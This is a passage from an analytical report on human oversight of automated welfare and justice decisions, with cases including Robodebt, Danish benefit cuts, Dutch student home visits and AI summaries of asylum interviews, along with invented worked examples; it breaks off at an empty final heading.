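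The admissions paper is from 2026 but covers decisions made in 2022, and the Dutch, Swiss and Joint Research Centre experiments all took place before 2024. The change since 2025 is mainly that there is more evidence from real decisions, which tends to show less deference than older laboratory research. A 2012 review of 74 studies, many of them in medicine and aviation, called automation bias fairly robust across fields. In contrast, *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment tools in criminal justice, concludes that the tools have had a modest effect or none on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright's bail study is an exception, at least for marginal cases.

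### What an override rate can and cannot show

Agencies that use advisory systems can count how often officials override them. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could override the program, but they changed the profile in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Poland abolished the system in 2019.

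The Polish clerks may well have been rubber-stamping, but the override rate that critics often cite cannot prove it. The table shows three invented offices that each review 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and override 100 of them, or 1 per cent.

| Office | Wrong results before review | Wrong results overridden | Correct results overridden | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
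| B | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,900 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

Reviewers in office A catch every error, those in office B miss 95 per cent of them, and those in office C do only harm. Telling the offices apart requires finding out which results were wrong. The Polish clerks may have had an excellent program, had too little time, or feared having to justify disagreeing with it. A clerk who disagreed with a profile might also have changed an answer on the jobseeker's questionnaire, which would not count as an override.

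High rates are no easier to interpret. Sele and Chugunova's participants changed 63 per cent of the predictions and made them worse overall.

Override rates can also depend on factors unrelated to the system's accuracy. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) studied caseworkers in St Louis who placed homeless households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarce. Caseworkers departed from the usual rule more often to fill places that opened up when people left one kind of accommodation, and less often when places were full. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that. The researchers inferred the usual rule from past placements, so caseworkers were not overriding a recommendation on a screen.

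Their mathematical model, which limits the number of overrides, shows why the override rate is a poor measure of how much good overrides do. Suppose a caseworker has two decisions left and can override only one. An override would achieve nothing in half of all cases and bring an average benefit of 10 points in the other half. Saving the override for the second decision would therefore bring an average benefit of 5 points, so she should use it on the first only if the benefit there is greater than 5.

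If every benefit doubles, the value of waiting also doubles, to 10 points, so she overrides exactly as often as before. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of distributions and for any number of remaining cases and overrides. Two offices could therefore have the same override rate even if one prevented catastrophes and the other made minor improvements.

An agency could test whether its reviewers defer too much by adding files with known errors to their ordinary work and counting how many of the errors they catch. It could also ask other officials to decide a random sample of the accepted cases again, using evidence from outside the databases and without seeing the computer's answer.

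### Whether independent information reduces deference

A reviewer who has only the system's data has little basis for disagreeing with its result. Speaking to the citizen, or to somebody who knows her, gives the reviewer one. This suggests that independent information should make reviewers less deferential. The best field evidence for this comes from child protection.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers at an American child welfare hotline who decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A program gave them a risk score based on government records, but a technical fault made some scores wrong, and nobody told the workers which ones. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

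The workers had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child, which the score did not take into account, but they could also look up the family's records. The study therefore cannot show how much of their resistance to the score came from the call and how much from their own check of the records. The caller was not usually the parent under suspicion, so the call gave workers information from outside the databases, but not the family's own account.

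Lee and colleagues also cite research on call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward for investigation, but the screeners' judgement reduced it to 9 per cent. The smaller gap shows that the screeners were not just passing on the algorithm's results, though it does not prove that their decisions were more accurate.

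The evidence from bail courts is much less encouraging. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. The data come from an American city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, the researchers developed a method of estimating the judges' accuracy.

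"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" finds that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. Judges can see defendants and hear from lawyers, but this extra information was not enough to make most of them more accurate than the algorithm.

The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found that these judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to dramatic events, which may help explain their better results. So the study shows that most judges in one city used independent information badly, not that such information is useless.

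### Why the screeners and the judges differ

De-Arteaga and her colleagues asked whether people resist wrong scores, while Angelova and her colleagues asked whether people's overrides improve on the algorithm. Both findings could be true of the same office. Reviewers can resist wrong scores and still do worse than the algorithm, because correct scores usually far outnumber wrong ones. If one score in ten is wrong, reviewers who override half of the wrong scores and only a tenth of the correct ones are showing real judgement, but for every 100 scores they correct five errors and create nine.

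The errors also differed in kind. A score made wrong by a technical fault may look strange to someone who has just heard about the family. A correctly calculated bail prediction can still turn out wrong, but no one in the courtroom knows whether the defendant will return for trial. Asking more questions gives the judge more impressions, some vivid and misleading, but doesn't settle whether the defendant will return.

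Many benefit decisions are closer to the first situation. Whether Marsh lives in the country is a fact about the present, and one telephone call to her children's school can confirm most of it. The bail study is therefore weak evidence against making that call, but much stronger evidence against letting an official cancel a fraud score because the household seemed honest. That official would be trusting an impression over a prediction, as the judges did.

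The official's choice of questions also affects whether a review can find an error. If the official asks Marsh only whether she flew abroad on 5 July, she will truthfully answer yes, which will appear to confirm the program's result. Asking where her children go to school could produce evidence that the result is wrong.

The timing of the system's advice may also matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgements worse when they saw it before judging than when they saw it afterwards. An agency could apply this by having one official record what the school said and another compare it with the flight data. That would be excessive for every case, but it could be reasonable for a sample or for decisions that would leave a family with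 no income.

None of these studies randomly gave some reviewers independent information about the person and withheld it from others. The admissions officers all had the recommendation letters, and none of Sele and Chugunova's participants had anything comparable. A benefit agency could run this experiment fairly cheaply with closed cases where it had already established the facts. One group of officials would see the match and the database entries, and another would also see what the school had said. The agency could then compare how many wrongful suspensions each group caught and how many correct ones each group mistakenly lifted.

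### When the reviewer reads an AI summary

The reviewers in these studies saw a score or short recommendation alongside the rest of the file. Agencies have also begun using AI to summarize the file itself, which puts another record between the reviewer and the person.

The Home Office tested a tool that summarised transcripts of asylum interviews. In an evaluation published in 2025, it reported that the tool saved officials an average of 23 minutes per case. It also reported that 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and it removed these from the pilot.

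An asylum interview checks a person's circumstances, because an official asks her directly about her life. An official who then decides the case from a summary is checking a record of that conversation. If a sentence in the summary is false, a reference lets the official look up the passage and see the mistake, but an omission has no reference to follow.

Suppose an official interviews Marsh for an hour, and she mentions in passing that her brother brought the children home by ferry. A summary might state that she flew out on 5 July with two children, describes Britain as her home, and has no return ticket. Another official could check all three statements against the transcript and find them accurate. But the summary would still omit the ferry trip, which explains the missing flight, so the official would make an omission error by relying on it.

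Reading the full transcript would prevent this but might use up the 23 minutes saved. As a compromise, reviewers could read one transcript in ten, chosen at random. If each full reading took 23 minutes, this would add an average of 2.3 minutes per case and keep nine tenths of the saving. The agency would learn how often its summaries omit something important, but this would not help the people whose transcripts nobody read.

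The tool is fairly judged against what officials do without it. They also skim long transcripts and leave things out of their notes. If an AI summary omits fewer important facts than an official's notes, using it could improve decisions even though some errors remain. The Home Office's accuracy figure does not show whether it does, because the figure covers faulty summaries and there is no matching figure for faulty notes.

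Language models have also improved considerably since the pilot, so 9 per cent is probably too high for a tool built now. Better summaries would contain fewer errors but might also make officials less likely to open the transcript. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that pilots and doctors trust automation heavily because they routinely use systems that work. An official who has read 200 faultless summaries has good reason to trust the next one and is unlikely to notice if it omits a detail such as a ferry.

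Marsh is best placed to notice, because she knows what she said and why it mattered. An agency could send her the summary before deciding and ask whether anything important is missing. This would take her a few minutes, and the agency would have little to do beyond reading her reply. It would be harder for asylum seekers, who often need a translation and may not know which detail the decision will depend on.

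## Who answers for a wrong decision

Elin Marsh may get her money back without learning who was at fault for stopping it. Several groups contributed to the suspension, and they are responsible for different things.

| Responsibility | Who has it in Marsh's case | What they did or could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The border agency, which keeps the passenger database | It could have warned users that the database has no ferry journeys |
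| System | The benefit agency's designers | They wrote a rule that treats a missing return flight as a move abroad |
| Individual decision | The official who opened her file after she complained | That official could have rung the school |
| Policy | The head of the benefit agency and the minister | They chose to stop payments first and ask questions later |

Correcting one of these faults may leave the others in place. If the border agency adds the ferry journey to its records, Marsh gets her money, but the program will still suspend payments to the next family that comes home by sea. The designers can prevent that by rewriting the rule, but somebody still has to repay Marsh.

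A data supplier's share of the blame depends partly on what it told the people using its data. The Home Office had warned HMRC about the limits of its travel data, so HMRC was mainly responsible for suspending payments based on that data.

The benefit agency can truthfully tell Marsh that the flight record belongs to the border agency, and the border agency can truthfully reply that it does not decide who gets child benefit. But if neither tells her who will correct the decision, both have deflected responsibility.

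### How blame disappears or falls on the wrong person

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that outsiders struggle to work out who is responsible, even if nobody is hiding anything. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, for example, the legislature, the tax office and the courts all contributed to the harsh repayments. Thompson argued that officials can still be personally responsible for their own contributions even if other people contributed too.

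Some of the people who contribute to a decision may work outside government. Employers report wages to HMRC, which passes the figures to DWP, whose software then adjusts the employee's Universal Credit. Adelmant and Raso (2025), in *Data Entry and Decision Chains*, argue that such chains make it difficult for anyone involved to recognise and deal with an error. Some people do not know that they are part of a chain. For example, a payroll clerk who enters the wrong amount may cut a colleague's benefit without finding out.

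Blame avoidance is more deliberate. In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, describes how politicians and officials protect themselves by managing the public story, delegating risky work, and following procedures that are easy to defend. If an agency head has a junior official sign every suspension, an outsider would have trouble telling whether the purpose is to catch mistakes or to protect the agency head if something goes wrong.

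The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The term compares this person, who shields the system from blame, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Sometimes nobody takes the blame. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks", in which a rule or process produces the decision and the people a citizen can reach have no power to change it. The call handler who saw Marsh's flight on a screen was in this position. Marsh's complaint went no further than him, so the people who could have changed the rule did not learn that it was failing. If the agency had then disciplined him for being unhelpful, it would have made him a moral crumple zone as well.

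### Whether human oversight makes deflection easier

Agencies often respond to worries about automation by promising that a person will oversee the system. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on such oversight and found that they assumed, usually without evidence, that people could do the job. If people cannot, he argues, requiring oversight creates a false sense of security, so agencies adopt systems they should have rejected and front-line staff take the blame when those systems fail.

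Green's argument starts from research showing that people often follow wrong advice and override good advice. The bail studies published since then mostly support him, but he acknowledges that child welfare workers overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The payroll checks in HMRC's child benefit pilot also caught many mistaken matches. It would be more accurate to say that reviewers rarely catch errors without independent information and time to use it. That narrower claim still covers many of the reviews that agencies promise.

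It is harder to show that oversight leads governments to accept systems they would otherwise reject. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a program's prediction of reoffending when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on the judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the prediction.

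Green replies that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence and has to be accurate if it does. This is a good objection to the court's reasoning, but it does not prove that the court would have banned the program if judges had lacked discretion. The South African Treasury's defence of bank checks is similar evidence, because it relied on a promise of fuller appeals than the regulations yet allowed.

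Green illustrates shifted blame with the arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the police officers who had used the match. The police chief blamed a poor investigation, and the detective and commanding officer were both disciplined. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers. The officers were still at fault for not investigating, as Green accepts, because a system with that error rate could supply leads if detectives treated each match like an anonymous tip. But the chief had given them a tool he knew was usually wrong, and blaming the officers for the arrest does not excuse him for that.

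Green goes further, claiming that requiring human oversight would make leaders less accountable even if the oversight worked. This claim is less convincing, because the law can hold a reviewer responsible for one decision and an agency head responsible for the system. Green would still allow human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned oversight works, and then obtain public approval before using it.

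### Averaging a year's wages

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful test of Green's argument because its leaders removed most of the human oversight and still avoided answering for the results for years. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, the scheme began in 2015 as a budget measure to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

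An invented example shows the effect of its averaging. A benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Tessa Hale earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$26,000 in total, and claims nothing. She then loses her job and earns nothing for the remaining 13 fortnights of the financial year. She claims the benefit for that period and correctly receives the full A$500 each fortnight, or A$6,500 in total.

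The agency's program has only her annual income. It divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. That income would have reduced her benefit by A$400, which is half of A$800, leaving A$100. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights and sends her a bill for A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

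Suppose Greg Lund had the same job and wages from July to December, but secretly claimed the benefit while he was working. From January he neither worked nor claimed. Someone earning A$2,000 a fortnight is entitled to nothing under this rule, so he owes all A$6,500 he received. Using averaging, the agency would bill him A$5,200 too. It knows when Hale and Lund claimed but not when they earned their wages, so it charges Hale, who claimed honestly, A$5,200 too much and Lund A$1,300 too little.

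Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, explained on the blog Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits have earnings that vary. Students are one example, because the Australian tax year, which runs from July to June, does not match the academic year. The government should have known this, because its departments already held data that contradicted the assumption of stable earnings (Carney 2026, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

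Checking the records would confirm that Hale earned A$26,000, and checking the calculation would confirm that the amount was divided correctly. But a payslip or a call to her former employer would show that she had stopped work in December. The rule was also unlawful, so the main fault lay with the policy rather than the Tax Office's data or an individual official's arithmetic.

### Taking people out and leaving citizens to investigate

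Before Robodebt, the government matched tax and benefit records, but compliance officers investigated the discrepancies. Robodebt eliminated most of these investigations. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the scheme's online phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

Carney compares 20,000 debts a year under the manual process with 20,000 a week under Robodebt. The scheme cannot have kept up that pace, which would have produced more than four million debts in four years. It raised 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. But the comparison shows how quickly an error could spread before anyone had reviewed the first cases.

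The department left people to disprove these debts, although it could have used its legal powers to demand the payslips and bank statements, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Hale might have struggled to get proof if her former employer had gone out of business before the bill arrived.

According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the Royal Commission's report called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm". This is evidence against abandoning human review, even if people do it badly. But an officer who only compared each person's averaged income with the tax record would have approved the same debts. The scheme needed officers who would obtain evidence of fortnightly earnings, or who had the authority to refuse to raise a debt without it.

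### Losing in the tribunal and carrying on

Some people got an independent tribunal to examine their debts. Carney, who decided some of these cases as a tribunal member, counts about 210 rulings against Robodebt at the tribunal's first tier. The government did not appeal any of them.

The first tier heard social security cases in private and did not publish its reasons. An appeal would have been heard in public, and a loss there would have been much harder to limit to one person's case. The Royal Commission found that the government had deliberately avoided appeals. By not appealing, officials could accept that one claimant owed nothing and keep sending bills to everyone else in the same position.

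The department also avoided making the formal decisions that people needed before they could go to the tribunal. Only roughly 400 of the 794,000 debts reached an external review. Most people paid, kept arguing with the department or gave up.

Other overseers did not make up for this. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had strong powers to investigate but left doubts about the scheme's legality out of published reports. The government kept the details of its method so secret that even the experienced barrister who challenged the scheme in the Federal Court did not know them. The scheme ended when the government conceded Deanna Amato's case.

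The problem of many hands explains only part of this, because some people involved knew about the legal risk. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that officials at the Department of Social Services warned in early 2015 that the plan might need a change in the law. The proposal that reached Cabinet was still misleading. The Royal Commission concluded that the secretary of the Department of Human Services, its most senior official, knew this and stayed silent, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The Commission also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

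Carney describes research by Jacob Priergaard, who points out that the department delivering benefits could not change the welfare policy set by another department. When the government demanded savings, the delivery department could mainly offer to cut the cost of its services or toughen enforcement, and Robodebt was meant to do both. This division of responsibility helps explain why officials wanted Robodebt to work, but does not excuse anyone who concealed that the scheme might be illegal.

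The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement that included A$475 million in compensation, and Carney puts the total cost at A$2.4 billion. The money came from taxpayers, so paying it did not hold the people who designed or defended the scheme accountable.

Robodebt also shows a weakness in Green's proposal. Cabinet had a written justification for the scheme, but it was misleading. Another would have achieved little unless outsiders could read and challenge it, so Green's demand for public approval matters more than his demand for a written justification. The Australian government has rejected the Royal Commission's recommendation to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents.

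### Which kind of review leaves someone to answer

Universal Credit shows how agencies can pass responsibility back and forth when a review checks records. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) normally bases an award on the wages HMRC reports to it. *Judicial Review Pre-Action Protocol Letter Before Claim* (2026), a template from the charity Child Poverty Action Group, is for claimants whose payslips contradict those figures. In the template, DWP replies that the earnings are correct because HMRC reported them. The template also covers cases where DWP has accepted that HMRC's figures were wrong but repeats the mistake in a later month.

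A charity would be unlikely to write a template for a problem its advisers hardly ever saw, though a template cannot show how often this happens. CPAG has also received reports of disputes about the feed taking up to three months. DWP's reply is wrong in law, because the regulations let it use other evidence if HMRC's figure appears incorrect. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) adds that when a new wage figure changes an award, the change does not count as a formal decision, so the claimant has to go through an extra stage before challenging it.

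A citizen who receives a reply signed by a named official may still not know who can change the decision. CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023) reproduces messages between DWP and a tenant called Timothy, who paid £860 of a £1,560 rent because he had the bigger room. The software divided the rent equally and allowed him £780. Three officials in turn sent him signed messages defending the calculation, but none addressed the size of his room. He nearly gave up, and DWP increased his housing payment only after a welfare adviser helped him persist.

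An official who checks the citizen's circumstances has more to answer for than one who checks only the records. If she restores Marsh's benefit, she can record that she rang the school on a certain date and that it confirmed both children were in class. If she is wrong, a supervisor or tribunal can see what she relied on and question it. She cannot simply blame another agency's data, because she decided what to believe.

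However, correcting one case may leave the fault in the system. CPAG also describes a claimant called Victoria, whose jobseeker's allowance ended in January 2020 when she started work. DWP's software continued to deduct £316.77 a month from her Universal Credit as though she were still receiving the allowance. An official called Ron accepted that she was right and repaid the money, but the software made the same deduction the next month. She had to ask for a correction at least five times. Ron had found the right facts and referred the fault to a technical team, but he could do little more.

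The tribunal members who ruled against Robodebt examined individual cases properly and gave reasons, but their rulings did not stop the department from averaging other people's incomes.

Records are more useful for finding those other people. The department had not labelled its Robodebt cases, so when the Royal Commission wanted to know how many had reached the tribunal, staff had to search the files for runs of identical fortnightly earnings. Actual wages usually vary, so a long run of equal amounts suggested that the department had used an average. Talking to Hale could reveal that averaging was wrong in her case, and a search of the records could then find thousands of people with the same problem without each of them having to complain.

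### An owner who can stop the system

One remedy is to name a person responsible for the whole system. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) uses "responsibility scrutability" to mean that outsiders can identify the official or institution responsible for an action. He treats it as a condition for accountability, not as accountability itself. HMRC's child benefit scheme did not meet even this condition, because it had no single senior owner.

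The system's owner needs the power to stop it and the money to repair it. Otherwise the agency has only chosen in advance who will be its "moral crumple zone", the person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Ron would have been a poor choice of owner, but the head of his technical team might have been a good one.

A system's owners also need to know how often it is wrong. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city's program for deciding who qualifies for welfare. The program had a product owner, who managed its development, and the city stated in its public register that caseworkers made the final decisions. But the city gave no error rate in its impact assessment, stating that errors happened but were too marginal to quantify.

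de Troya and colleagues suggest that the city may also handle complaints one at a time and so miss patterns. They worked this out from documents and from interviews and workshops with eight people, and they did not observe any wrongful refusals. Even so, an owner without an error rate has no good basis for calling the errors marginal.

Powerful people were in charge of Robodebt, and some knew about its legal problems. Naming someone as responsible for the scheme would not have been enough without consequences for staying silent. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended letting the Public Service Commissioner investigate former agency heads, so that leaving the job would not end the inquiry. It also called for better ways for front-line staff to report problems and a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

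### Reasons that state the evidence

Agencies should also have to state what evidence they used about the person and what they assumed. In an honest letter, the department would have told Tessa Hale that it did not know what she had earned between January and June, and had divided her annual income by 26. She and whoever approved the letter's wording could then have seen the mistake at once.

Such reasons would be easy to produce, because a program can print the entries and the formula it used. They would also make it harder for an agency to blame its data supplier. In Hale's case the Tax Office's figure was correct, and the letter would show that the department had misused it.

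Reasons alone would not have helped most people with Robodebt debts, though, because many claimants trust an official calculation or lack the time and confidence to challenge it. A remedy that depends on every citizen noticing the error will leave most errors in place. CPAG quotes Timothy as saying that without his adviser he would have believed what DWP told him.

### Correcting the register and every similar case

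When a citizen proves that an entry is wrong, the agency should have a duty to get it corrected at its source and in every system that copied it. In September 2022 a British tribunal cancelled a woman's alleged Universal Credit debt of £163.73. Nearly four years later the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) asked her employer to deduct the money from her wages and told her that it had no record of the ruling, according to GB News' *DWP accused of ‘institutional carelessness’ after chasing quashed debt*.

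Finding similar cases requires more work. The agency would have to label each decision with the rule and data behind it, which the Australian department had not done for Robodebt. With those labels, officials could use one successful challenge to list everyone the same fault might have affected. They could then correct simple cases in bulk and contact people whose cases needed more evidence.

Australia has introduced part of such a duty. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in 2024, can publish important rulings from its private hearings. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies, and an agency has three months to state what it has done about a problem referred to it.

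The first referral, in December 2024, concerned how the department had allocated earnings to benefit fortnights. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts, although the council that advises on administrative review declined to hold an inquiry. Carney welcomes the new powers but notes that the tribunal did not detect another unlawful system, which automatically cancelled unemployment payments.

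At 20,000 debts a week, an agency using an automated system could raise another 260,000 in the three months before it had to report. After a strong ruling against a rule, the agency should therefore pause the debts that depend on that rule while it investigates.

An agency can reasonably object that a single tribunal member may be wrong, and that pausing a large system after every loss would let one mistaken ruling disrupt payments or debt recovery for thousands of people. The law could meet this objection by requiring an agency that loses on a point affecting many cases either to appeal in public or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. Under that rule, the Australian government would have had to defend income averaging openly after its first defeat or stop using it.

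## What each kind of review costs agencies and citizens

Agencies usually give cost as their reason for checking records instead of circumstances. Ringing a school about two children takes staff time, as does tracing everybody affected by a faulty rule. A record check takes little staff time when a computer does it, but it can take hours when an official has to read the file. The table compares the two kinds of check in general terms.

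| Cost or risk | Record check | Circumstances check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Almost none if automated, sometimes hours by hand | Minutes for a telephone call, hours for a visit |
| Skill | Knowing what each database covers and omits | Asking useful questions and judging the answers |
| Delay | Short, unless another agency must supply data | Often weeks, while people find documents |
| Consistency | High if everyone applies one rule to the same data | Depends on the official and on how well the citizen explains |
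| Intrusion | Often invisible, but may cover millions of people | Obvious to the citizen, and severe in a home visit |
| Openness to fraud | Misses what nobody entered | Misses lies that nobody verifies |

### Rechecking benefit cuts in Denmark

Danish municipalities had to reread thousands of files after their shared benefits system, KY, cut people's social assistance unlawfully. The cuts came under the 225-hour rule, explained in the parliamentary ombudsman's report *Borgere blev trukket i kontanthjælp på grund af mangler ved it-system* (2023). A municipality reduces the benefit if somebody has received it for at least one year out of three and has not done 225 hours of ordinary work in the past 12 months. People are exempt if their ability to work is too limited for an ordinary job. KY was supposed to assign the decision on each cut to a caseworker, but it sometimes reduced the payment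 before anyone had sent the person a decision.

Danish municipalities reviewed every case in which the 225-hour rule had reduced someone's benefit, according to *Opfølgning på fejl i administrationen af 225-timersreglen* (2023), a letter from their association, KL. About 13,600 people had lost money under the rule, and KL estimates that 500 to 1,000 of them lost it without a prior decision. Fifteen of the 98 municipalities found no such error. *Korrektioner af sager vedr. 225-timersreglen*, from the municipalities' IT company KOMBIT, puts the repayments at 12.65 million kroner, covering 3,147 monthly payments.

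AlgorithmWatch put the time at 30 minutes to three hours per case. If that applied to one file for each of the 13,600 people, the work took between 6,800 and 40,800 hours, and the municipalities repaid between 310 and 1,860 kroner for each hour of checking. The lower figure is probably close to an hour's wages for the staff who did the checking. But even if 1,000 people shared the money, they received an average of 12,650 kroner each, a lot for somebody on social assistance.

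This was mostly a record check, because officials were looking in the files for a missing decision. Phoning all 13,600 people for 20 minutes each would have taken about 4,500 hours, less than the lowest estimate for reading the files. But it would have been the wrong check, since few people could reliably say whether they had received a particular letter years earlier.

Record checks can also require a lot of skill. Newstalk ZB reports that staff at New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) take about two years to learn the ministry's complex systems and the law. HMRC thought its payroll check was too complicated for temporary staff.

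The Danish municipalities were inconsistent even though they shared one program. Auditors found unlawful cuts in 11 of the 20 municipalities they examined and in 16 per cent of cases, according to the local government news site DKNyt. The 16 per cent figure is well above KL's later national estimate of about 5 per cent of people. KL also says municipalities had been unsure how to interpret parts of the rule.

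Checking records often works better when people give wrong information. In *ANAO reveals more than $5 billion in incorrect administration of age pension* (McLaughlin, 2026), auditors found that Australia's benefits agency had overpaid pensioners by A$3.67 billion over three years and underpaid others by A$1.33 billion. Almost three quarters of the errors involved undeclared or wrongly declared assets. If an official asked these pensioners about their savings again, many might give the same wrong answer, but a bank could supply the figure.

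### Home visits to Dutch students

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, made checks that were more intrusive than asking a school about attendance. Students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used an algorithm to help choose which of them to investigate. It gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, were in vocational education or lived near their parents. Inspectors visited the selected students' addresses without warning, and could look at the bedroom and ask neighbours who lived there. Students who failed the check had to repay the extra grant and could also be fined.

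In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found this selection discriminatory because DUO had no adequate justification for the criteria. DUO was more likely to investigate students with a migration background, although the algorithm did not use ethnicity or nationality. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students.

Opponents of circumstances checks see this case as an example of what an inquiry into how someone lives can involve. A government inspector the student has never met judges whether her bedroom looks lived in. She may feel unable to refuse the visit because refusing looks like guilt. The inspector sees the room on only one day and may misjudge it, since a student who spends every weekend with her parents may keep few clothes there. Honest students also go through these visits, which comparing two databases would not require.

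An invented example separates the fault in choosing whom to visit from the fault in the visits themselves. In each of two groups of students, 20 per cent of claims are false. The agency visits 200 students in group A and 50 in group B. Its inspectors catch 80 per cent of the false claims they check, but wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the honest students they visit.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
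| Students visited | 200 | 50 |
| False claims caught | 32 | 8 |
| Honest students visited | 160 | 40 |
| Honest students wrongly accused | 8 | 2 |

Even if the inspectors never made a mistake, four times as many honest students in group A would have to let them in. If the agency chose students at random, the burden would be equal, but inspectors would still accuse some honest people. Because the agency visited group A four times as often, it might wrongly conclude from the 32 and 8 false claims alone that group A cheats four times as often and that its selection was justified.

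The authority's finding of discrimination concerned how DUO selected students. Whether the agency could have used a less intrusive check than visits is a separate question. It needed evidence from outside the address register, because a student dishonestly claiming the larger grant would register at the false address. But it could have asked for a tenancy agreement and proof of rent payments first, and visited only if these were missing or contradictory. Some students would have forged a tenancy agreement, so a few visits might still have been necessary.

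Checking records can be intrusive too. Amnesty International reports that Danish authorities look for benefit fraud by merging data on millions of residents' movements, citizenship and family relationships. The agency responsible argues that this has a legal basis. People Amnesty interviewed also described the psychological toll of surveillance by investigators and caseworkers, so large-scale record checks had not replaced personal inquiries in Denmark.

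### How agencies measure their own errors

Agencies already check people's circumstances to measure how often they pay the wrong amount. In Britain, DWP takes a random sample of claims, and specialist reviewers read each file, interview the claimant and ask for evidence such as bank statements. American states run similar checks for food assistance, called quality control. Their reviewers interview the household and may confirm details with an employer or landlord, and federal officials recheck some of the cases. Both countries look beyond the files because a file would not reveal, for example, a partner nobody had mentioned.

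A random sample includes people who never complained, so it avoids the main problem with appeal figures. If reviewers find errors in 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen awards, the true error rate is probably between 8 and 12 per cent. But the same sample may include only 50 awards from one region. If five of those are wrong, the region's rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 21 per cent. HMRC's pilot likewise included too few families in Northern Ireland to give much warning of the errors there.

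Agencies also learn less from these samples about the people they refuse. The British statistics cover people receiving benefits, so they omit anyone wrongly refused. American quality control does sample refusals and terminations, but reviewers judge those mainly from the case file. If an agency refused someone because of an incorrect record, reviewers may therefore check the case against that same record.

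Other weaknesses come from how agencies classify and collect the results. DWP counts some claimants as overpaid because they did not provide evidence or cooperate with the review, although correctly paid claimants can also fail to respond. American states had a financial interest in low error rates, and the federal government published no national rate for 2015 or 2016 because the states' data were unreliable.

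A published total may also leave out crucial information, such as whether people were overpaid or underpaid. *'Shocking': Payment error leaves half of beneficiaries out of pocket* (Pennington, 2023) reports that almost half of the beneficiaries in a New Zealand sample were on the wrong amount, but the result did not separate the two. In a later survey, covered in RNZ's *Fifth of beneficiaries paid too little, MSD survey shows* (2024), four in ten people did not receive the right amount.

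Agencies could learn more from these interviews by recording, for each error, whether any database they already used could have revealed it. They could then estimate how many wrong decisions come from bad records, which largely determines whether checking citizens' circumstances leaves fewer errors than checking records.

### New Zealand's suspensions in 2026

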